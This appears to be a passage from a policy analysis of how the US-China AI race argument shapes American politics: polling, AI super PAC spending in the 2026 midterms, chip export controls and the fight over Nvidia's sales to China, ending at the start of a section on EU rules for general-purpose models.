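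Small differences in the answer scale also affect poll results. Gallup found that 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 43% called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important and another 34% called it somewhat important. Together these make 77%, close to Gallup's figure. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the two strongest answers, compared with 34% among Democrats.

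Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Supporters of the race argument warn about losing a lead that few voters believe the country has, though some voters might take the warning as a reason to catch up.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to measure how wording affected support for federal oversight of AI. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reported that support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards. The question about mandatory standards offered "no regulation" as the alternative, with users responsible for any illegal activity. That is a weak alternative, and it is not the race argument. Still, the lowest figure was a clear majority. Only 16% of respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI, which Congress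 had tried to do the year before.

### The campaign groups and their advertisements

The industry's main campaign group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of candidates. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that funds the group, said of AI that "this is also a race with China" (CryptoSlate, *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*). In April 2026, the group's leaders were still describing light regulation as crucial to that race (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

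*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to a committee that courts Democratic voters and one that courts Republicans. Public First Action, which wants binding safety rules, received $40 million from Anthropic and also funds a committee for each party. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned mainly against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry.

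Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that by 6 November, groups that favor regulation had outspent industry groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Money from frontier developers went to both sides, as it had in the fight over SB 1047.

China was less prominent in the advertisements than in the industry's statements to the press. CNN describes one advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, that talked about "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China but never mentioned AI. Another called Gober a "MAGA warrior", while the same network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". Koltai examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Public First Action's committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. These examples are too few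 to establish how often China came up, but campaign consultants on both sides evidently expected appeals to party loyalty to work better than any argument about AI.

In New York, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act (CNBC). The group said in its first advertisement that the law would create a "chaotic patchwork" that would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe" (The Hill, 2026). That line doesn't mention China, although opponents of the law also use the race argument against it. Despite the advertisement, Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, told CNBC that the group supported the RAISE Act.

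### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. With a few races still unsettled on 17 November, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

Leading the Future did badly in the general election, losing all three competitive races that Gage lists it as entering, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. The Democrats backed by Public First Action won, among them Scott Wiener, the author of both California bills, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed all lost.

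Party explains most of this result, rather than support for AI safety. The same network, with the same views on AI, won with Democrats and lost with Republicans. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future won the seat, and the Republican backed by Public First Action lost. Gage warns that nearly all the candidates the two newer groups defeated were Republicans in a year when their party lost more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' spending from the national swing against Republicans.

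Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Yet 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI for the Democrats' victories. But an issue can matter to voters without changing which party they vote for. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale, and AP-NORC had found that few Americans thought either party handled AI better.

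Voters gave their clearest verdicts on data centers, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Frontier developers need that capacity, so restrictions on this scale could slow them far more than a duty to publish a safety plan would. Voters approved these restrictions without any matching restriction in China. However, people who live near a data center bear its drawbacks themselves but share the benefits of any American lead with the whole country, so they could support the race in general and still vote against a data center nearby.

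### Why public support had not produced a federal law

Until 2026 few politicians risked much by ignoring these polls. People can tell a pollster they want AI rules and then vote on prices or immigration. In July 2026, candidates were still not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Voters also disagree about who should write the rules. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress who left the rules to the companies or the states could claim some public support.

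Even a popular bill has to get past a few powerful people. Committee chairs largely decide which bills receive a hearing and a vote, and Ted Cruz, who has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee since January 2025, called opposition to the state moratorium a gift to China. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Trump invoked China against both a testing order and a slowdown. The race argument doesn't have to persuade most voters, or even most lawmakers, if it persuades the people who can stop a bill. This is the most plausible version of the political claim, and it is consistent with the polls.

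Campaign money can have a similar effect. A group that spends $8 million against one candidate also warns every other politician considering sponsoring an AI bill. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups after November. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats take over the committees when the new Congress convenes on 3 January. They will decide which bills advance and can demand documents and testimony. Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), expects subpoenas early in the year but notes that they are hard to enforce. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask frontier developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Such questions can expose a weak safety program but don't require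 the company to improve it.

Passing a new binding federal law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republican votes. Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, could then veto the bill. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would have to win over roughly 30 House Republicans and a dozen Republican senators.

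Hashim nevertheless expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. It would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because the defeat could lead to a change of advisers and because AI companies are softening their opposition. This is possible, but it assumes that the election changes Trump's mind about the race with China, even though voters' complaints were mostly about other things.

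Democrats are also wary of China. WilmerHale expects them to investigate companies that host Chinese models and the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to Chinese buyers. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has already promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the department. The new majority may well try to impose binding rules on American developers while tightening controls on what China can buy.

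## Chip export controls: what they require and of whom

US controls on chip exports to China bind American companies. Since October 2022, chipmakers have needed a license to sell their most powerful AI chips to China, a rule the US government imposed without waiting for China to accept a matching limit. Washington is therefore willing to impose unilateral rules on at least some technology companies, even when they lose sales as a result. However, the duties fall mostly on chip sellers. The controls don't stop frontier developers from buying as many chips as they like in the United States and training whatever they want on them.

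### How the license requirement works

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to lead in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act and keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes restricted goods, software and technology in technical detail. One entry covers advanced AI chips and another covers computers that contain them.

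Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a company that wants to sell a data center chip abroad has to answer four questions:

1. Is the chip powerful enough to be on the list?
2. Where is it going? The rule covers countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.
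3. Who owns the buyer? A Chinese company that buys through a subsidiary in another country faces the same treatment as one that buys from China.
4. Does an exception apply? For chips in a less powerful tier, the seller can notify BIS and ship if it raises no objection within 25 days.

If no exception applies, the seller needs a license. BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial, so it will normally refuse them. It presumes approval for most buyers in covered countries that are not under an arms embargo.

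The controls also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, says they prevent Chinese companies from hiring factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan to make advanced AI chips.

Under the U.S. Code, a person who willfully breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. Civil penalties can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The bureau can also bar a violator from exporting.

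### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its rapid progress on supercomputers when it announced the first controls. BIS issued the rule without first publishing a draft for comment. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

The 2022 rule restricted chips only if they exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* gives the limits as 4,800 on a scale of processing performance and 600 gigabytes per second. A powerful chip could therefore be legally exported if its interconnect was slow enough. Nvidia developed the H800, a degraded version of its H100, to comply with the rule, as Gregory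 Allen told the House science committee in written testimony. DeepSeek has used H800s.

BIS concluded that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as chips that were. In October 2023 it therefore dropped interconnect speed from the test and added "performance density" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its processor's area in square millimeters. Without this measure, a buyer could get around the rule by combining many small chips that each fell below the limit.

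The 2023 rule puts data center chips into two tiers. A chip belongs to the more tightly controlled one if it has either:

- total processing performance of at least 4,800, or
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The lower tier, for which sellers can use the 25-day notification, covers chips that miss those thresholds but have either:

- total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
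- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are on the list only if they reach 4,800, and their sellers can use the notification too.

### Why the rule caught the H100 and missed the H20

Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

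Bit length is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number it multiplies. Chips such as the H100 perform about twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits, so the formula gives roughly the same score either way. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest score counts.

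The speeds below come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Both chips use Nvidia's GH100 processor, which has an area of 814 square millimeters, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| Total processing performance | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
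| Treatment of sales to China under the 2023 rule | License, with a presumption of denial | Outside both tiers |

The H100 scores more than three times the main threshold. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the speed shown here, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros, a shortcut the rule doesn't count. The South China Morning Post reports the same score, 15,832, for the H200, a later chip with the same processing power and better memory.

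The H20 scores well below 4,800 but only 32 points below 2,400. Its density of 2.9 would have put it in the lower tier if it had reached 2,400. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia deliberately kept the H20 within both limits by cutting down the GH100.

The score leaves out memory, which usually limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The Institute for Progress found that the H20, though poor for training, was highly competitive on price for some of this work. The government later required a license for the H20 as well. McGuire notes that Chinese companies can also rent American chips through cloud services, because the controls stop them only from owning and operating the chips.

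Fixed thresholds become stricter in effect as the best American chips improve. Del Sozzo (2026) estimated that the controls create a 23.6-fold performance gap, and found that changes already proposed at the time could shrink it to 3.54-fold.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers in countries that BIS considered safe, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

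The control on weights would have affected frontier developers more directly than any earlier export rule. A developer would have needed a license or an exception before sending a covered model's weights to a data center abroad. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm briefing, described the rule as targeting frontier models as well as the compute to create them. It advised companies to work out how the rule would affect their plans for training and deploying models.

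The rule's other new duties applied to data center operators. They could apply to become "validated end users", approved buyers that can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment, but had to meet security conditions in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet some of the security conditions.

These measures overlap in part with California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047, which would also have made developers secure their weights. But the Diffusion Rule did not make developers test their models for dangers or report accidents, and it put few limits on a developer that kept its weights in the United States. It also didn't restrict open models, so a developer would have needed permission to send private weights to a foreign data center but not to publish them for everyone, including China.

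BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements due to take effect on 15 May and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Developers therefore never had to comply with the rule's control on the weights of their own models. Gibson Dunn had expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating Trump's officials, and they did leave the 2022 and 2023 limits on chip sales to China in place. The rule also required licenses for chip sales to much of the world, so its withdrawal doesn't show that the control on weights was the problem.

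### Enforcement

The largest recent penalty for breaking these rules is the roughly $252 million that Applied Materials, a California chipmaking equipment company, agreed to pay in February 2026. In 2020 the government had added one of the company's Chinese customers to the Entity List, which names organizations that Americans need a license to supply. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials sent machines worth about $126 million to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and then on to that customer, without a license. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS for Illegally Exporting* (2026). The company must also audit its compliance program several times.

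Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, supplied a Chinese customer that was on the Entity List because of its work on military and nuclear simulations. Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of $95 million. The agencies coordinated their cases, so the company owed a little over $140 million in total, according to Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement*.

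Both cases concerned the Entity List rather than the thresholds for AI chips. Breaches of the thresholds are harder to catch because smugglers can move chips through several companies and countries. In autumn 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million and containing restricted Nvidia parts to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). In December, insiders alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into such smuggling. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*).

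Honest sellers have had problems with the agency too. BIS processed license applications more slowly during the first year and a half of Trump's second term, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) that penalties rose over the same period while government training on how to comply slowed.

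### How the controls differ from a safety rule

California's SB 53 is a useful comparison because it binds frontier developers and is already in force.

| | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Diffusion Rule's control on weights (never enforced) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that sell or ship chips | Companies that hold the weights of the most advanced closed models | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue |
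| Harm it aims to prevent | China using AI to strengthen its military | Rivals obtaining American models | Catastrophes involving American models, whoever causes them |
| Who bears most of the cost | Chip companies and their Chinese customers | Developers with data centers or customers abroad | Developers |
| Effect on training in the United States | None directly | None directly | No permission needed, but large developers must publish and follow a safety framework |

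Chip controls can cost a company far more than SB 53 does. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls took effect. SB 53 mostly holds developers to promises they had already made, and its largest fine is $1 million. Expense therefore cannot explain why Washington accepts chip controls but resists safety laws.

Businesses also raised familiar objections to the 2022 rule. One told BIS that companies would have to check tens of millions of components, software products and other items. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about "imposing unilateral controls that create an unlevel playing field". It simplified parts of the rule, and in 2023 it restricted more chips.

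Chip controls and domestic safety rules differ most in how they affect the race. Chip controls are meant to slow Chinese developers a lot and American ones hardly at all. If they delayed only Chinese developers, by two months, a nine-month American lead would grow to eleven, whereas a safety rule that slowed only American developers would shrink it. Chip controls could even speed up American developers, because chips for China can compete with newer American ones for scarce memory and manufacturing capacity, as the Institute for Progress points out.

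Someone who makes the race argument can therefore support chip controls and oppose safety rules without contradiction. The controls show that the United States will sometimes bind its own companies even if China does not do the same, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept a rule that slowed its own developers.

Chip export controls are also an imperfect test of the political claim. BIS wrote the 2022 rule under powers Congress had granted four years earlier, so no legislator had to vote on it. No similar law lets an agency require developers to test their models, so Congress would have to pass one despite the objections the FRONTIER Act has met.

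Still, BIS's reasons for the controls support part of the case for safety rules. In 2023 it warned that frontier models could help people design weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. SB 53 addresses some of the same dangers. China's military could do more with such a model than a lone criminal could, but keeping chips out of China does not stop a criminal from misusing an American model.

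Chip controls could also offset the delay caused by a safety rule. If the controls delayed Chinese developers by two months, the United States could adopt a rule that delayed its own developers by two months and still keep the lead it started with.

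## Chip export controls: the fight to loosen and tighten them, 2025 to 2026

Chip controls protect the American lead only as long as the government keeps them in place. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration tightened the limits on Nvidia's sales to China, then left them much looser than before. Congress has since tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Supporters of looser controls and supporters of tighter ones both say their policy is the one that would beat China.

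### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay just under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and canceled commitments. Three months later the administration assured the company it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over China's exports of rare-earth magnets.

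In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the controls, since a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to China's military.

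Lutnick defended the H20 sales partly by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. But on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is just one generation behind its best chips, if the government received 25%. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the processing scale in the 2023 rule.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, put this into a rule in January 2026. For chips that score below 21,000 on that scale and have limited memory bandwidth, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters have to meet several conditions:

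- American buyers must have enough of the chip, and making it for China must not use up factory capacity that they need.
- Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their specifications.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

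Because the chips enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff.

Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records in November 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that all four Chinese companies highlighted by the committee were on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that exporters had applied to send. It approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. It was unclear how many chips had reached China.

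These approvals are hard to reconcile with Trump's decision in May 2026 to call off a voluntary testing order because it might get in the way of the American lead. Selling a competitor several hundred thousand advanced chips could also reduce that lead. If the chips sped up Chinese developers by a month, the lead would shrink as much as if a safety rule delayed American developers by a month. The two positions are consistent only if selling the chips helps the United States in some other way, as Nvidia says it does.

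### How each side uses China

Nvidia argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy its chips will buy from Huawei instead, paying for Huawei's next generation of chips and writing software for Huawei's hardware. Huawei could eventually sell the chips and software together abroad, while Nvidia would have less revenue to spend on research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

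The argument against chip export controls, like the race argument against safety rules, is that a unilateral rule burdens an American company and helps a Chinese competitor. Huang has made both arguments. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and complained that American states might produce fifty new sets of AI regulations.

Nvidia's version is better supported in one respect, because its lost sales are measurable. But it isn't clear that selling China more chips would do much to hold back Huawei. The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips whatever the United States does. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 within weeks of the American decision that allowed its sale. Huawei's output also depends on both customer demand and how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make. McGuire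 argued in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis of China's chip deficit that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

Supporters of tighter controls think American chips help a rival. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December 2026 that "losing this race is not an option" and that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing Huang of putting profits before national security. Warren also wants to restrain AI development at home, but she said Americans agreed about the Chinese military whatever they thought of AI regulation.

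Much of this disagreement depends on how long the race will last. A chip sold today can help train a model this year, but Huawei would need years to turn extra revenue into better chips and factories. Someone who holds the dominance doctrine and expects AI to become decisive soon should therefore worry more about today's sales. Nvidia's argument is more persuasive to someone who expects the United States and China to compete for decades.

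### From GAIN AI to the defense bill for 2027

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Warren first tried to limit the sales with the GAIN AI Act. It would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defense bill, the NDAA.

Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist. But Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge quantities of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill. They stood to gain from priority access, so this was partly a fight between American companies. The White House sided with Nvidia, and negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final NDAA that December. A month later, the BIS rule included a version of the bill's central idea, the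 condition that American buyers have enough chips.

Three other measures replaced it in 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes what they would do. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

| Bill | Main requirement | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Companies must offer advanced chips to American buyers first | Passed by the Senate in October 2025, then dropped from the final NDAA |
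| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | The published NDAA text bans licenses for the most advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Leaders agreed to include it in the NDAA; inclusion in the published text unconfirmed |
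| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls | Same as the Chip Security Act |

The OVERWATCH Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, which the existing controls largely allow. The MATCH Act partly addresses Nvidia's warning about Huawei, because Chinese factories need foreign equipment to make competitive chips. It would affect Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. After negotiations, the drafters replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

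The MATCH Act also shows that a government can respond to unfair competition without giving up a rule. If American companies would lose sales to Dutch or Japanese competitors, Washington can press those countries to adopt the same limits. It has much less power to get China to adopt a matching safety rule.

Senator Banks got the OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing soon denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its own defense bill that month by only 216 votes to 212, but the narrow margin is weak evidence of how members view chip controls. Most Democrats voted no because they opposed Trump's war in Iran, according to Lee (*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*,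 2026).

Trump was negotiating with Xi Jinping, and in September Warren and other Senate Democrats held a news conference to press him about the talks, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Warren asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

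A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. News organizations reported on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Jensen Huang does not believe she has any. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted on 10 November that the scandal would help the chip bills. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, approved them on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing at which Jensen Huang testified. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was the first time Scott had signaled support for them.

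### What the published text keeps

House Republicans published the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, describes two of the bill's chip provisions in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). The first would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran. The second would cap shipments of the chips it covers at half the volume shipped to U.S. customers.

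The ban closely resembles the main part of the OVERWATCH Act. RIA Novosti's report does not name any of the three acts or mention location tracking, chipmaking equipment, remote access or a congressional veto over licenses, so it is unclear from the report whether those parts survived. The bill was not yet law, and Trump could still veto it.

The cap repeats a condition of the January rule, so at most one chip of a given kind could still go to China for every two that went to American customers. Congress would therefore make part of Trump's policy permanent as well as limit it.

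The ban would not change much at first, because Trump had left Blackwell chips out of the December 2025 deal. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under license and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. As with California's SB 53, lawmakers were mostly turning existing practice into a legal duty. But the ban would stop a president from offering China better chips in a trade deal.

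### Huang's testimony on smuggling

Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. At the December hearing, Huang conceded with regret that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed later resisted Nvidia's attempts to inspect some of the chips in its data centers, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia followed the export rules but could not control what happened to chips after selling them to computer makers.

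Because of smuggling, the controls slow Chinese developers less than the thresholds suggest. Smuggling also weakens Nvidia's case against the controls, because Chinese buyers would have less reason to pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were an adequate substitute.

Days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would make foreign companies that rent out its chips install software that can track the chips for US government audits. This is close to what the Chip Security Act would require, but Nvidia could drop the policy at any time. Banks was skeptical of the company's new attitude, saying it had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

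Trump posted during the hearing that the investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important. Senators still wanted to question Lutnick, whom the committee expected on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

### Whether chip controls are a precedent for safety rules

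Rivalry with China can lead the US government to impose binding rules on powerful American companies against their wishes. Nvidia is the world's largest chipmaker, and Trump praised its chief executive even while senators were questioning him. The company still could not remove the 2022 and 2023 controls, and congressional leaders agreed to tighten them despite its lobbying. Republicans, including Mast and Banks, led much of this effort, although Trump wanted to sell China more chips than they did. Scott asked whether American companies could "be entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight", a question a senator could also ask about the companies that build frontier models.

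The controls also show that companies can comply with duties they would probably call unworkable in a safety bill. Nvidia has to let an outside laboratory test its chips before they go to China, and its Chinese customers have to control who uses them. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have put a similar duty on cloud companies to identify their largest customers. The laboratory only checks a chip's specifications, though, which is far easier than judging whether a model is dangerous.

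Chip controls are a poor precedent for most safety rules, mainly because they restrain a rival. To support audits or a power to stop a model's release, lawmakers would have to accept at least a small risk that American developers will fall behind. Nvidia tried to persuade Congress that the chip controls would help China in the long run. Its failure suggests that lawmakers don't defer to every company that invokes the race, but they may simply have found the opposite argument more convincing. The spying allegations also helped the controls' supporters, and supporters of a safety bill may have no comparable scandal to cite.

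The second weakness is presidential discretion. Between April 2025 and January 2026 the administration banned a chip, allowed it, took a share of the revenue and then allowed a much better chip, all without a vote in Congress. A safety rule that the president could waive just as easily would give developers good reason to lobby the White House instead of complying. The NDAA text would fix this only for the most advanced chips and leave the Commerce Department to decide on the rest. Congress could avoid the problem in a safety law by writing the main duties into the statute, as California did.

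Critics also point out that chip controls can be loosened in trade deals. This is a serious weakness in the controls, but it matters less when comparing them with domestic AI rules. China bargains for American chips because it wants them. American companies would seek relief from a law that makes OpenAI hire an auditor, but China would have little reason to offer magnets in exchange for its repeal, particularly if it believes the law slows OpenAI down.

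The export-control precedent best supports rules that keep American technology away from rivals, such as security standards for model weights or checks on foreign customers who rent large amounts of compute. Supporters of those rules can fairly say that Washington already accepts such burdens for the sake of the race. Supporters of audits, safety tests and limits on release would have to show either that these rules barely slow development or that the added safety is worth the delay.

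## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union (EU) has put binding safety duties on the developers of frontier models, whereas US chip controls bind American sellers in order to slow China. The EU acted without a matching commitment from the United States or China. The duties are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. European leaders adopted it while warning that Europe had fallen behind the United States and China. But most of the companies that build the strongest models are American, so Europeans who use a version of the race argument mainly worry about losing to an ally.

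### The attempt to replace the duties with codes of conduct

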